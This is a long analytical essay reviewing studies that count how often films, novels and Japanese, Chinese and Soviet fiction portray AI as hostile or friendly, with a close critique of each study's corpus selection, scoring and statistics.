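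Many films would also fit more than one of Hammele's storylines. In *Ex Machina* (2014), the robot Ava is the prisoner of a man who intends to replace her with a newer model. She kills him and leaves the young man who helped her locked inside the house. This is a liberation story from Ava's point of view and a threat story from the two men's. The designer Chris Noessel has scored each work's tone on a scale, which avoids a forced choice between storylines, though someone still has to decide how Ava's conduct affects the score. Researchers at the University of Tsukuba analysed how AI characters in fiction live alongside people and found that the characters' roles and degrees of autonomy vary, which a division into good and evil would hide.

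Hammele's period ends before the release of ChatGPT. Boyd, in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, includes more recent films, among them *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) and *Mercy* (2026), in which an AI acts as a judge. Jason Boyd is a science fiction author, and his count is an enthusiast's. He classified 157 films by how they turn out for humanity:

| Outcome | Films | Share |
|---|---|---|
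| AI becomes dangerous, but people stop it | 81 | 52% |
| AI causes no catastrophe | 56 | 36% |
| AI destroys, enslaves or permanently rules humanity | 20 | 13% |

AI is dangerous in the first and third groups, which total 101 films, or 64%. This is the highest share in any count of whole films, but it calls for caution because Boyd doesn't explain how he chose the films and at one point gives their number as 61. He was collecting films to study doom, so he was probably more likely to remember those that depict it.

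His categories also don't exactly match hostility. As he points out, the computer in *WarGames* (1983) isn't evil. It nearly starts a nuclear war because it is playing a game. He puts *Blade Runner* (1982) under "no doom" because its artificial people don't threaten civilisation, although they murder several individuals. Hammele's category of threats to individuals is meant for such cases.

People stop the AI in 81 of the 101 films in which it becomes dangerous. Boyd attributes this to the demands of storytelling, since mainstream films need a resolution and a permanent catastrophe is hard to follow with a sequel. The Royal Society used a similar argument to explain why there should be many menacing machines, which is that stories need conflict. Counting menacing machines therefore gives a much gloomier impression of the same films than counting disasters.

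### Killing machines and disturbed minds

An older count distinguishes machines that kill from machines that have a reason to kill. Robert Fisher of the University of Edinburgh has long maintained a website, *Representations of Artificial Intelligence in Cinema*, which lists films with AI in any form, even in the background. He leaves out television and most animation. Because he wants to know how films depict minds that aren't human, he also excludes cyborgs, which have human brains, and androids, which films usually give humanlike minds.

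In *AI and Cinema* (2002), Fisher applied these rules to a survey of 256 films. He removed 36 with cyborgs, 20 with androids and 117 that nobody had yet classified, which left 83 with what he calls true AI. In 46 of those the machine is "mindless", meaning it is not self-aware, and he describes these machines as "largely" efficient killers. "Largely" presumably means more than half, so between 24 and 46 of the 83 films (29% to 55%) feature mindless killing machines.

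In the other 37 films the machine has some kind of mind, and Fisher thought their picture of AI was "not a healthy one". In another part of the essay, *The Robots are Insane*, he writes that almost all of these machines behave abnormally, in ways ranging from obsession to pathological insanity. He offers several explanations. Audiences expect a machine to be stronger and think faster than a person, so if people are to win, the machine must have some weakness, and madness can provide one. Madness is also easier for viewers to understand than a technical fault in the machine's reasoning, and it flatters them by letting them feel saner than the computer.

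This explanation works well for HAL, whose breakdown gives the surviving astronaut a reason to disconnect him. But abnormal behaviour is much broader than hostility. Fisher includes *The Wizard of Oz* among the 37 films, and its Tin Man wants a heart. He also includes *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), about a robot boy who spends centuries longing for the love of the woman who adopted and then abandoned him. The boy is obsessive, but he doesn't threaten humanity. Adding the "mindless killers" to the "insane minds" therefore doesn't show that nearly every machine in cinema is a menace.

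Excluding androids probably also made the machines look more villainous. *Representations of Artificial Intelligence in Cinema* notes that films about nearly human machines can become stories about slaves or a lower caste. Such films are more likely than most to side with the machine. Liberation stories make up 30% of Hammele's corpus, and a rule like Fisher's would remove at least some films of that type.

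### Television and the decisive moment

Fisher left out television because there were too many episodes. Hammele also kept to films, as did Peiro and colleagues. Saffari and colleagues say their study is limited because it covers only films, but at least 14 of their 108 robots come from television, including five from the animated series *Love, Death & Robots*.

Leaving out television could matter a good deal. HAL appears in two films. Data was a regular character on *Star Trek: The Next Generation* for seven years, but a study of films can include him only because of the later *Star Trek* films. A count by hours on screen would give him far more weight than HAL. Television may also favor friendly machines in general, because a machine that returns every week has to get along with the other characters. This is only a guess, since some series are about conflict between humans and machines.

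*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) covers television, films, novels and 95 science books, 824 works in total. To build this test for AI models, researchers from Google DeepMind and Princeton University asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, recall each decision, and suggest other things the machine could have done. This gave them 9,056 questions. They then had people judge the possible answers to 51 of the questions. What the machine did in the story agreed with human judgement only 21.2% of the time.

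The remaining 79% is the most damning figure in this literature, and it depends heavily on which moments were chosen. WALL-E, the rubbish-collecting robot of the 2008 film, gets a question about the day he finds a living plant, but none about the centuries in which he simply did his job. HAL's question is about whether to let an astronaut back into the ship after killing his colleague. Crises like these give a machine the opportunity to do something dreadful. One of the decisions comes from *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, rather than from a story in the ordinary sense. It concerns a hypothetical AI that could turn everything, including people, into paperclips. Bostrom had the machine decide badly in order to illustrate a danger.

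The researchers relied on the language model's memory instead of processing the works themselves. They acknowledge that it made mistakes, such as giving Skynet the goal of preserving the planet, when in the film it wants to preserve itself. Such mistakes hardly matter for their purpose, because an invented dilemma can test a model as well as a remembered one, but they matter more for a count of fiction. Relying on the model's memory also affects which scenes are included, presumably favouring those that people have written about most.

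### Why the counts disagree

For each study, the table gives the result that comes closest to measuring the share of machines that are hostile. The figures for Hammele's book come from Kurpicz-Briki's summary.

| Study | Selection rule | Unit | Closest result to a hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saffari and colleagues | Popular films with a robot, rated above 5 on IMDb | Robot | 17% of servants and assistants disloyal |
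| Peiro and colleagues | IMDb keywords for robots and AI | Segment of synopsis | 27% of classified segments labelled "antagonist" |
| Fisher | Films with AI, even in the background; no androids or cyborgs | Film | 29% to 55% with mindless killing machines |
| Hammele | Western feature films, narrow definition of AI | Film | 41% with a threatening AI, if each film counts once |
| Oliveira and Yadollahi | Popular films with social robots | Film or franchise | Violent robots slightly rarer than sociable ones |
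| Boyd | Not stated | Film | 64% with a dangerous AI |
| *SciFi-Benchmark* | Works and moments recalled by a language model | Decision | 79% at odds with human judgement |

Much of the spread probably comes from the difference between films about AI and films that merely contain it. A plot needs a source of trouble, and in a film about a machine, the machine is the obvious choice. In other films the trouble comes from elsewhere, so the machine can simply be useful. In *Iron Man* (2008), the computer JARVIS helps the hero run his house and his armour while human villains try to kill him, and in *The Fifth Element* (1997), a robot barman serves drinks. *Alien* (1979) is one exception, since the crew has to contend with an android as well as the alien. But R. Z. Nicolet's amateur survey of 2025 found that AI goes wrong in 53% of the films centred on it and in about 19% of the others.

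With two rates so far apart, the overall result depends heavily on the mixture. If *c* is the proportion of films in a corpus that centre on AI, then

share in which AI goes wrong = 0.53*c* + 0.19(1 − *c*)

The result would be 50% if nine in ten films in the corpus were such films, but 22% if only one in ten were. The choice of films can therefore more than double the share, even if every film is judged correctly.

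This fits the table reasonably well. Hammele and Boyd concentrated on films in which AI matters to the story, and both found a threat in a large share of them. Saffari and colleagues included any popular film in which a robot plays a part, and they say that *Star Wars* isn't about robots. So the complaint about Hollywood has some basis for films about AI, where a threatening machine is common and may appear in most. It is much weaker as a description of all the machines on screen, because it ignores the many robots that work for people without incident in films about other things.

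The selection of films can't explain all of the spread in results, because some of these researchers would classify the same machine differently. A battle robot that kills whoever its owner tells it to kill is an efficient killing machine by Fisher's standard, but it would rate highly on the loyalty standard that Saffari and colleagues applied to servants.

The results also depend on whether researchers count films, robots or outcomes. In *Terminator 2* (1991), one robot tries to kill a boy and another protects him, so the film may count as hostile even though only one of its two robots is. A count of films in which the machines win would exclude it, because the protector destroys the attacker and then has himself lowered into molten steel so that nobody can use his parts to build Skynet.

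## Are machines in novels and in Japanese fiction friendlier than those on screen?

Nearly all counts of fictional machines use films. The best-documented exception comes from Japan and deals mostly with print. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) analysed 115 AI systems from works published between 1912 and 2019. Ninety-three first appeared in novels, among which the team counts short stories, 12 in comics, seven in films and three in plays. Fifty-five of the works came out first in Japan and 52 in the United States. This corpus differs from the mostly English-language film lists in both medium and country, so if its machines are friendlier, either could be the reason.

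The researchers wanted to help engineers choose suitable stories for explaining their work to the public. Many early stories predate the term "artificial intelligence", so a keyword search wouldn't find them, and the researchers turned to the country's association of science fiction writers. Osawa (大澤), in *想像力のアップデート* ("Updating the Imagination"), a project report for 2019, describes how the critic Sanzo Kusaka wrote eight model entries and assembled a panel of ten specialists, who contributed roughly five to ten entries each. The panel included experts on Chinese and on Russian and Eastern European science fiction, but the final list of 115 works includes none first published in China or the Soviet Union. It does include *Beatless*, a novel by Satoshi Hase, who co-wrote the article.

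Two experts then scored each machine on a five-point scale from 0 to 1 for nine traits: friendliness, generality, consciousness, language, learning, connection to a network, membership of a crowd, physical presence and human shape. For example, a machine that looked like an animal got 0.25 for human shape. The experts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86, but their agreement doesn't show whether the panel picked typical machines.

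### Four types of machine

The team used cluster analysis to sort the machines into types. This method treats a machine's scores as coordinates, so that machines with similar scores lie close together. The distance between machines *a* and *b* is

distance = √[(*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + …]

where *a*₁ and *b*₁ are their scores on the first trait, *a*₂ and *b*₂ their scores on the second, and so on. The software starts with 115 groups of one machine each. At every step it merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread of scores within groups. The researchers settled on four groups and named them.

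| Type | Machines | Mean friendliness | Typical work | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 18 | 0.58 | Anything from babysitting to weapons | Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |
| Human-like | 46 | 0.84 | Housework | Astro Boy |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.56 | Military | HAL 9000, the warplane Yukikaze |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.82 | Running facilities | Skynet, Wintermute in *Neuromancer* |

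The "machine" type consists of simple devices with little language or consciousness. Buddies are conscious but look like tools or vehicles, and infrastructure systems are spread across a network.

Osawa and colleagues define friendliness as how friendly an AI is to humans, so a higher score should mean a friendlier machine. The high average for Astro Boy's type fits this reading. They don't explain the ends of the scale, however, and a score of 0 could mean either hatred or indifference. The average for the whole corpus, with each type weighted by its size, is

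(18 × 0.58 + 46 × 0.84 + 26 × 0.56 + 25 × 0.82) / 115 ≈ 0.73

An average of 0.73 means that hostile machines are a minority in this selection, though not that 73% of the machines are friendly. The 115 machines' scores add up to about 84, which is 31 points less than if every machine had scored 1. Each machine on the two lowest steps, 0 and 0.25, accounts for at least 0.75 of that shortfall, so there can be at most 41 such machines (31 / 0.75), or 36% of the corpus.

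A type's average friendliness is a poor guide to individual machines. Skynet belongs to a type with an average of 0.82, while HAL, which killed far fewer people, belongs to the least friendly type. This can happen because friendliness hardly affected how the machines were sorted. The average human-like machine and the average buddy have a squared difference of 0.69 in human shape but only 0.08 in friendliness. Skynet is in its group because it is a network, and most of the other systems in that group manage buildings and other facilities.

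The scores within the infrastructure type also vary enough that it could include several machines like Skynet. Their standard deviation is 0.33, which is large for scores that cannot exceed 1. The published average and standard deviation would both result if, for example, eighteen machines scored 1, two scored 0.75, one scored 0.5, two scored 0.25 and two scored 0.

Friendliness is hard to interpret for HAL's type, whose most common task is military, because "friendly to humans" doesn't specify which humans. The film counts have the same problem with loyalty. It is also uncertain how much the types differ in friendliness. The team marked no significant difference between any two of them, but human-like machines are clearly friendlier than buddies in a standard test on the published averages and standard deviations. The team may have omitted the mark by mistake.

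The infrastructure type first appears in 1970, in Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net*, about an AI that runs on a telephone network. In the team's table, it accounts for 11 of the 29 machines from 1996 to 2019, while the human-like type fell from 32 of 74 in the previous half-century to 7 of 29. The article's text divides the works between the periods somewhat differently. Osawa and colleagues link the new type to the spread of computers and telecommunications, which is plausible. But Asimov had computers managing the world's economy in 1950, so the 1970 date partly reflects which works the panel chose.

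For the same reason, the 0.73 cannot settle how common hostile machines are. The panel looked for variety across periods and media, and for works that were influential or unusual. When several machines were alike, it kept only the original. If fifty authors had copied the robots of *R.U.R.*, the corpus would include only Čapek's. It would likewise leave out fifty copies of a faithful robot butler. This rule suits a catalogue of ideas, but finding out whether hostile machines dominate fiction requires counting the copies.

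### Other counts of novels and stories

Very few studies have counted how often novels portray AI as helpful or harmful. Cave and Dihal's survey classified hopes and fears without counting them. For *Navigating AI Portrayal in Speculative Fiction (1950-2015)*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Beentjes (2023) took most of the corpus from their list and used software to look for helpful and harmful AI in the text of the books. The corpus had 39 books because Beentjes could use only those available through the Internet Archive, a free online library.

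Beentjes drew up two lists of about 70 words each, one related to "helpful" (such as "benefit" and "support") and the other to "doom" (such as "destroy"). Words from the "helpful" list made up at least one in a thousand words of the text in 27 of the 39 books. Words from the "doom" list reached that level in only two.

This evidence for friendly machines in print is weaker than it looks, because some words were counted even when they had nothing to do with help or doom. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a computer has kept five people alive in order to torture them forever, yet four of the story's sentences were counted as "helpful". One is about a punishment that would never "serve to diminish his hatred", and another describes a monstrous bird's neck "supporting" its head. The book with the highest doom score, *The Ascension Factor*, is set on a planet named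 Pandora, and "Pandora" was on the doom list.

Beentjes acknowledges these errors. The software was supposed to pick out sentences about AI first, but it also accepted sentences such as "Now, there were screams nearby." The comparison is also weak because words like "serve" and "support" are common in almost any English prose, while "obliterate" is rare. A book with no AI in it would probably score as helpful too. To learn anything about AI from the word lists, a researcher would have to run them on novels without AI and see whether the gap between the two lists was different.

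In a small but more informative check, Beentjes examined by hand one sentence about a robot from each of ten novels. Five of the robots moved, spoke or acted in some way like living beings. The other five were mostly just useful, like the robot luggage cart that rolls through a hotel lobby in William Gibson's *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988). Novels, like films, evidently have background machines that few people would remember if asked to list fictional AIs.

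Large digitised collections of books have not yet produced a count of hostile machines, though they ought to solve the problem of the small corpus. Beentjes adapted software from a 2020 study by Mariona Coll Ardanuy and colleagues, who used nineteenth-century English text to detect sentences that treat a machine as if it were alive. This does not show whether the machine is hostile. Most recent fiction is also in copyright, and a search for "AI" misses older stories for the reason Osawa's team gave.

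Most other work on print is interpretive. *The Artificial Alien* (Klass, 1983) traced how robots in science fiction changed over the century. The earliest were creatures of flesh and blood whom people saw as potentially hostile, and attitudes shifted later. This agrees with the history from *R.U.R.* to Asimov, but Klass gives no proportions for either period.

Nobody has shown that machines in novels are friendlier than those in films. Osawa and colleagues recorded the medium of each work but published no friendliness scores by medium, and with only seven films in the corpus, a comparison would mean little anyway. There is some reason to expect a difference, because publishing an odd novel risks far less money than making an odd film, although novels need conflict just as much as films do.

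### Astro Boy and the Terminator

People who say that Japan imagines friendly robots and the West hostile ones usually start with Astro Boy, known in Japan as Atom. In Osamu Tezuka's comic, a scientist builds a robot boy to replace his dead son, then sells him to a circus because he doesn't grow. A kinder professor rescues him, and Astro uses his enormous strength to protect people. Doraemon, a robot cat from the future who helps a hapless schoolboy, followed around 1970, and both characters became national favourites.

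Ueda and Kimura (植田 and 木村, 2017) write in *「人工知能」と「人間」が共存する社会* ("A Society in Which 'Artificial Intelligence' and 'Humans' Coexist") that the Japanese have always admired humanlike robots. They link the popularity of humanlike robot characters to Japan's early start in research on such robots. They argue that Japan and the West differ most deeply on whether a robot can have a mind. In their account, Western Christian civilisation reserves minds for humans and denies them even to animals, and Hollywood and Japanese animation therefore take opposite views of robots.

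The historian Tomoji Odori offers a Buddhist version of this explanation in *ロボット・宗教・ジェンダー* ("Robots, Religion, Gender") (踊, 2022). He discusses an android of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion, which has preached at a temple in Kyoto since 2019. Odori suggests that the belief that even plants and soil can attain Buddhahood makes it easier to see a Buddha-nature in a machine. He also describes Gakutensoku, often called Japan's first robot, which he dates to 1926. Its maker, the botanist Makoto Nishimura, designed it to do no work, unlike Domin's robots, which were meant to be the cheapest possible workers. Gakutensoku appeared to meditate and then, as if inspired, moved a pen.

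Yet Odori also notes that *R.U.R.* came out in Japanese four years after the Czech original and attracted much attention. The English translation had appeared a year earlier. Japanese readers therefore knew the story of the robot revolt almost as soon as British and American readers did, and decades before Astro Boy.

Astro Boy is also less reassuring than his reputation suggests. People in the comic buy, abuse and scrap robots, and in "The Blue Knight", a storyline from the mid-1960s, robots rebel and Astro sides with them. In essays published in 1989, the year he died, Tezuka complained that readers took the comic for a promise that technology would bring happiness. In the final report on the project, Osawa (大澤) recounts an argument from a convention discussion that robots in post-war works such as *Astro Boy*, like aliens, serve to confront people with different values. Klass's title also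 connects robots with aliens. On this reading, Astro's kindness matters less than how people treat someone who isn't one of them, which is also the question in *Frankenstein* and in Data's trial.

The Japanese works in the corpus of Osawa and colleagues include plenty of unsettling machines. In Kobo Abe's *Inter Ice Age 4* (1959), a scientist builds a computer that can predict the future, and its forecast of his behaviour leads to his death sentence. The computers in *Voice Net* collect people's secrets and gradually take over the management of their lives. *Beatless* explores how Lacia, a networked intelligence with the body of an attractive girl, can use her appearance to steer people's decisions. These machines are neither killers like the Terminator nor simple friends. In Western fiction, R2-D2, Data and the Minds of the Culture are too prominent to be treated as exceptions to a rule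 that machines are hostile.

The usual examples also differ in their audiences. *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon* are for children, while *The Terminator* is a violent film for adults. Astro Boy looks much less distinctively Japanese when compared with American children's stories such as *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and *WALL-E*. A fair comparison would match works by audience and genre, and select them by the same rule in both countries.

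Nobody has measured the difference, and religion is a weak explanation for it. Buddhism is also important in China and Korea, so if it produced friendly robots in Japan, it should have had a similar effect there. A kindly robot also doesn't show that a story's view of the future is benign. Osawa and colleagues cite the scholar Jennifer Robertson, who criticised the Japanese government's picture of a future with robots for confirming sexist ideas inherited from classic science fiction.

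The film counts are little help because Saffari and colleagues' list included almost no Japanese animation. Chris Noessel added countries of origin to his survey of AI on screen, but in *Untold AI* (Sci-fi Interfaces, 2018) he called the subject "a diversion" from his main question of what stories about AI are missing.

The best available test is probably a comparison by country of the friendliness scores in Osawa's data. His team recorded a country and a friendliness score for every machine, and the corpus is almost evenly divided between Japan, with 55 machines, and the United States, with 52. The article gives no averages by country, but the team offers the data on request, and the comparison would take minutes. It would cover only works that Japanese experts considered important, including American works that had made an impression in Japan. The team also planned to collect entries from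 abroad, but according to Osawa (大澤), the pandemic and a delay in publishing the article pushed the main part of that work past the end of the project in March 2022.

### China and other countries

A comparison of Japan with "the West" leaves out most of the world. Cave and Dihal addressed this in *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection of essays on how different cultures have pictured intelligent machines. Its contributors interpret stories, philosophy and policy but do not count portrayals, so the book can show that a country has a certain kind of story but not how common it is.

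Four of the chapters deal with China. The philosopher Bing Song observes that the prospect of machines overtaking humanity has caused less panic there than in the West. She connects this with Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought, which places human beings within nature, not above it, and expects constant change. People who never believed they ranked above everything else would be less affronted by a more intelligent being. Her argument is about philosophy, though, and novelists don't always share the views of their country's philosophers.

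In his chapter on Chinese stories about artificial beings, the science fiction scholar Yan Wu goes back to ancient times. The best-known early example is in the *Liezi*, a Daoist book. A craftsman named Yan Shi presents King Mu with an artificial performer who sings and dances so well that the king takes him for a man. At the end, the performer winks at the king's concubines. The king wants to execute the craftsman, who saves himself by taking the figure apart to show that it is made of leather, wood, glue and paint. The machine misbehaves, but the danger is to its maker, and the king ends up full of admiration.

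A much later Chinese story is closer to Domin's factory. In Wei Yahua's "Conjugal Happiness in the Arms of Morpheus" (1981), a scientist marries a robot who obeys his every wish. He becomes lazy and tyrannical, and when he drunkenly tells her to burn his research papers, she does. A content analysis would record a perfectly loyal machine that ruins a man's life, so the story is hard to use as evidence that Chinese fiction is either friendly or hostile to robots.

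Soviet fiction had both hostile and friendly robots. In *Imagining AI*, the Russian author Anton Pervushin divides them into "the evil robot" and "the funny robot". His chapter's title refers to Elektronik, a robot boy who escapes from his inventor's suitcase in a 1964 children's book. Elektronik has much in common with Astro Boy, and he comes from a country with no Buddhist majority and no equivalent of Hollywood.

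The chapter on Japan, by the anthropologists Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White, is about engineers who try to build robots with "heart". Katsuno and White treat the supposed difference between Japan and the West as politically useful, not simply as a fact about two cultures. Companies and governments can use the image of a robot-loving nation to sell products and promote policies, so they have reason to repeat it whether or not Japanese novels and comics support it.

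## Have films become kinder or harsher to machines?

Thinking machines have become much more common in films since the 1970s. Whether films treat them any better depends largely on the year in which the comparison starts. An increase in the number of machines can be mistaken for a change in how films treat them. Someone who used to see one killer computer every few years and now sees one every summer may conclude that Hollywood has turned against AI, even if the number of friendly computers has grown just as fast.

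### How many films have AI in them

The most useful figures on how often films feature AI come from *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, an article in the newsletter Stat Significant. It used a model trained to classify more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries by whether the film has an AI character, such as a robot or a sentient virtual assistant, and whether that character is humanity's friend or enemy. The share of films with an AI character rose substantially in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, reaching nearly 15% of mainstream films in the 2020s.

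The article doesn't report how often the model was wrong, and even small error rates matter when a category is rare. Suppose that 5% of films have an AI character. If the model finds all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other films, it will flag almost 10% of films in total. The share of films with AI characters is therefore less certain than the rise in that share, because errors would produce a false rise only if they grew over time. That is possible if Wikipedia's editors summarise recent films in more detail and mention more minor robots.

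The model classed the AI as a villain in roughly half of the films that had one, and this proportion has stayed about the same for seventy years. If that is right, and about 15% of mainstream films now have an AI, then about 7.5% of them, or one in thirteen, have a villainous one. In a decade when only 4% of films had an AI, the same proportion would have meant one in fifty. Villainous AIs can therefore be much more common in films than they used to be without any change in how films treat machines.

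### Ninety years of scores

In his 2018 survey for Sci-fi Interfaces, Chris Noessel tried to measure directly how films and series treat AI. He began with the titles that he and eight others could think of at a workshop, then added more from a Wikipedia list and a few that IMDb users had tagged with AI. He left out comedies like *Austin Powers* because it is hard to tell which parts are only jokes. The survey covered works from *Metropolis* (1927) to 2017. It included 120 works when he tallied their countries of origin, and 103 of those were at least partly American.

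Noessel scored each work's tone from −2 (very negative about AI) to +2 (very positive). *The Terminator* gets −2 because nothing in it balances the evil machine. The *Transformers* films get 0 because they have both good and bad robots.

Sci-fi Interfaces describes the yearly averages as very negative at the start and high in the 1950s, when films had several friendly robots. The averages were neutral to bad from 1960 to 1980, then moved towards balance, ending slightly below zero in 2017. A straight trend line through them rises over the whole ninety years, so Noessel concluded that AI's reputation on screen has been improving.

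Very few films support the early part of this trend. Noessel names two from before 1950, *Metropolis* and the German film *Der Herr der Welt* (1934), and both are negative. He attributes the high scores of the 1950s to *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), *Forbidden Planet* (1956) and *The Invisible Boy* (1957). *Forbidden Planet* isn't in the list he first published, so he presumably added it later. Boyd's dataset includes a Soviet film, *Loss of Sensation* (1935), that isn't in Noessel's list.

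Because there are so few early films, the answer depends on where the comparison starts. Films have become kinder to machines since 1927 but harsher since 1951, because scores fall from the high marks of the friendly robots to an average slightly below zero. Since the 1960s or 1970s, films have become a little kinder or have hardly changed. Stat Significant's flat line covers only seventy years, so it leaves out the two early films that make Noessel's trend look encouraging.

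A straight trend line makes this worse. With the usual method of fitting one, a film's influence on the slope grows in proportion to its distance from the middle of the period. If the middle is about 1990, *Metropolis*, the single film from 1927, is 63 years away and has more than twelve times as much influence as a film from 1995, which is five years away.

### What a running average hides

Noessel also published a running average, which shows for each year the average score of all works up to that point. The first few works move such an average violently, and later ones barely move it. Suppose that the two earliest films scored −2 and the three from the 1950s scored +2:

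- after two films: (−2 − 2) / 2 = −2
- after three films: (−2 − 2 + 2) / 3 ≈ −0.67
- after five films: (−2 − 2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 5 = +0.4

The third film raises the average by 1.33. By the 120th work, with the average close to zero, another score of +2 would raise it by less than 0.02. The curve therefore fluctuates less as the list grows, however films portray machines. Noessel acknowledges this and says he expected it.

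A running average can also hide a complete reversal. If sixty works averaging +0.5 were followed by sixty averaging −0.5, the running average would fall from +0.5 to 0 without ever becoming negative.

One of Noessel's main findings is that the 1960s were the high point of positive AI, yet he describes the yearly scores from 1960 onward as neutral to bad. The running average was high in the 1960s because of the three films from the 1950s.

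He avoided part of this difficulty in one comparison by averaging only works from the previous 35 years, roughly those a typical cinema-goer might have seen on release. For about thirty years after 1973, this average was more positive than the average of all works. It became the more negative of the two in 2003, the year of two *Matrix* sequels and *Terminator 3*. The gap was never large, and by 2017 the two averages were nearly identical.

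### One man's scores

Noessel calls his scores arguable and his scale deliberately crude. Nobody else scored the same works, so there is no kappa to measure agreement. The examples he explains suggest that another viewer might often score the works differently. He gives *Star Trek: The Next Generation* +2 because of Data and disregards Data's murderous brother, Lore, but in *Transformers* he lets the bad robots cancel out the good ones.

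This matters most for *The Invisible Boy*, in which a friendly robot, Robby, defeats an evil supercomputer. By the rule used for *Transformers*, the film should probably score 0. That change alone would lower the average after five films in the calculation above from +0.4 to 0, and leave only two films as evidence that the 1950s were cheerful about machines.

How Noessel counted works also affects the later scores. He entered eight episodes of the television series *Black Mirror* as eight works, but all seven years of *The Next Generation* as one. He also entered every *Transformers* film separately, which adds five scores of zero between 2007 and 2017, so some of the recent movement towards balance comes from a single franchise. Noessel knew that long series such as *Terminator* carried too much weight, but he thought that correcting for this would take too long.

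### The same fear in different forms

Paula Murphy of Dublin City University examined more than fifty films from the 1950s to 2020 for her book *AI in the Movies* (2024). Writing in The Conversation (2024), she called the fear of AI on film "remarkably consistent", though she sees more questioning of it and more positive portrayals in recent decades, citing *WALL-E*. She also describes how the setting of the fear changes, connecting it with the Cold War in the 1950s, the space race in the 1960s and 1970s, videogames in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s.

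Boyd, whose count extends to 2026, also describes how the typical machine changed from period to period:

| Period | Typical machine | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s–1950s | Robot as worker, double or mad scientist's creation | *Metropolis*, *Forbidden Planet* |
| 1960s–1970s | Computer that governs people | *Alphaville*, *Colossus* |
| 1980s | Lovable robot or military killer | *Short Circuit*, *The Terminator* |
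| 1990s | Intelligence in a network or simulation | *Ghost in the Shell*, *The Matrix* |
| 2000s | Enemy in a continuing machine war | *Terminator Salvation* |
| 2010s | Companion that understands people | *Her*, *Ex Machina* |
| 2020s | Household product or global information system | *M3GAN*, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* |

These are interpretations, and a reader can find exceptions to each of them, but Hammele's more systematic study supports them. According to Kurpicz-Briki, Hammele found that threatening machines from the 1970s to the 1990s relied mostly on physical strength or resilience, while those of the 2010s relied on cunning, manipulation or their connections to other systems. Her study had only 29 threat films across five decades, and Colossus was already part of a network in 1970. Still, the change is plausible, and it resembles the rise of networked machines after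 1970 that Osawa and colleagues found in the mostly printed stories they studied.

A change from physical strength to manipulation isn't obviously a change for the worse. Ava in *Ex Machina* harms far fewer people than Skynet does, but viewers may well find her more disturbing. On Noessel's scale, a machine that strangles people and one that lies to them could both score −2.

Murphy also finds that films increasingly blur the line between people and machines. In Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), the robot son looks like an ordinary boy, while the human son comes home from hospital connected to tubes and wires. In later films, such as *Transcendence* (2014), people move their minds into computers. Murphy told Gregory (2024), on the podcast *AI in the Movies*, that it was probably too soon to call this a trend.

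Murphy was less cautious about another change. She took *Atlas* (2024), in which the heroine reluctantly links herself to an AI-driven combat suit to fight a rogue AI, as a sign that films are starting to separate good AI from bad. But Robby had already fought a supercomputer in 1957, and one Terminator fought another in 1991. If anything is new, it is how often such pairs appear, which would take a count to establish.

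### Did films turn against AI after 2020?

A few well-known films can't settle this question, because the trend they suggest depends on which ones are chosen. The robots in *Interstellar* (2014) help an astronaut crew, and the one in *Big Hero 6* (2014) is a nurse. *M3GAN* (2022) has a murderous doll, and *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) has a program called the Entity that can corrupt any information system. These four suggest that films became harsher to AI around 2020. Other films from the same years don't fit that pattern, including *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), whose machine wants to exterminate humanity, *The Creator* (2023), in which people hunt down AI beings, and *The Wild Robot* (2024), whose heroine raises an orphaned gosling.

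Such a pattern can easily arise by chance in a small sample. If half of all AI films were hostile in every year, and someone drew five at random from before 2020 and five from after, one group would have at least two more hostile films than the other about 34% of the time. Ten or so films are therefore too few to show that the balance has shifted, though they can show which themes were popular.

Choosing the most popular film of each year doesn't help. When superhero films are the most popular, the AI is likely to be the voice in the hero's suit. If a horror film or a spy thriller is the most popular a few years later, the AI will look more sinister even if superhero films still have helpful AIs.

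The larger counts don't settle the question either. Boyd includes many threatening machines from the 2020s but reports his outcomes as totals for the whole century. The films he names as ending in complete catastrophe range from *Colossus* in 1970 to *Mother/Android* in 2021, with no obvious cluster near the end of that period. Stat Significant covers the 2020s and finds no change in the share of villains, although a change in the last two or three years would hardly show in a seventy-year series.

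Because films take years to make, they are unlikely to show a quick response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The makers of *M3GAN* and *Dead Reckoning* had chosen their villains and finished their main shooting before then, so neither film can be a reaction to it.

### Technology, politics and the film business

The obvious explanation for these changes is real technology, which accounts well for what the machines look like. The teenager in *WarGames* (1983) could hardly have dialled into a military computer from his bedroom before home computers had modems. *Her* (2013) could show a man falling in love with the operating system on his phone because audiences already talked to their phones.

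Technology explains the number of such films less well. Computer scientists speak of "AI winters", periods when disappointment with the technology reduced funding and research, and Sci-fi Interfaces dates two of them to 1974–80 and 1987–93. Noessel found that the number of works about AI did not closely follow these winters. *Star Wars* and *Demon Seed* came out during the first, in 1977, and *RoboCop*, *The Next Generation* and *Terminator 2* came out during the second. Murphy remarks that film-makers were imagining humanlike AI as soon as the field had a name, citing *Forbidden Planet* and the Dartmouth College workshop that launched the field, both in 1956. The film was in cinemas that spring, before the workshop met in the summer, and its writers owed more to earlier stories about robots than to computer science.

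The Cold War explains why so many machines in films of the period control nuclear weapons, but not whether a film presents them favorably. In *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), a visitor from space says his people have given robots permanent power to destroy any planet that turns to aggression, and that Earth must live in peace or be destroyed. In *Colossus* (1970), the computer Colossus makes humanity much the same offer. Noessel counts the 1951 film among the high points for AI, while Boyd lists *Colossus* among the complete catastrophes. Both films respond to the fear of nuclear war with the same remedy, but in the earlier one the robots belong to a wise and courteous visitor.

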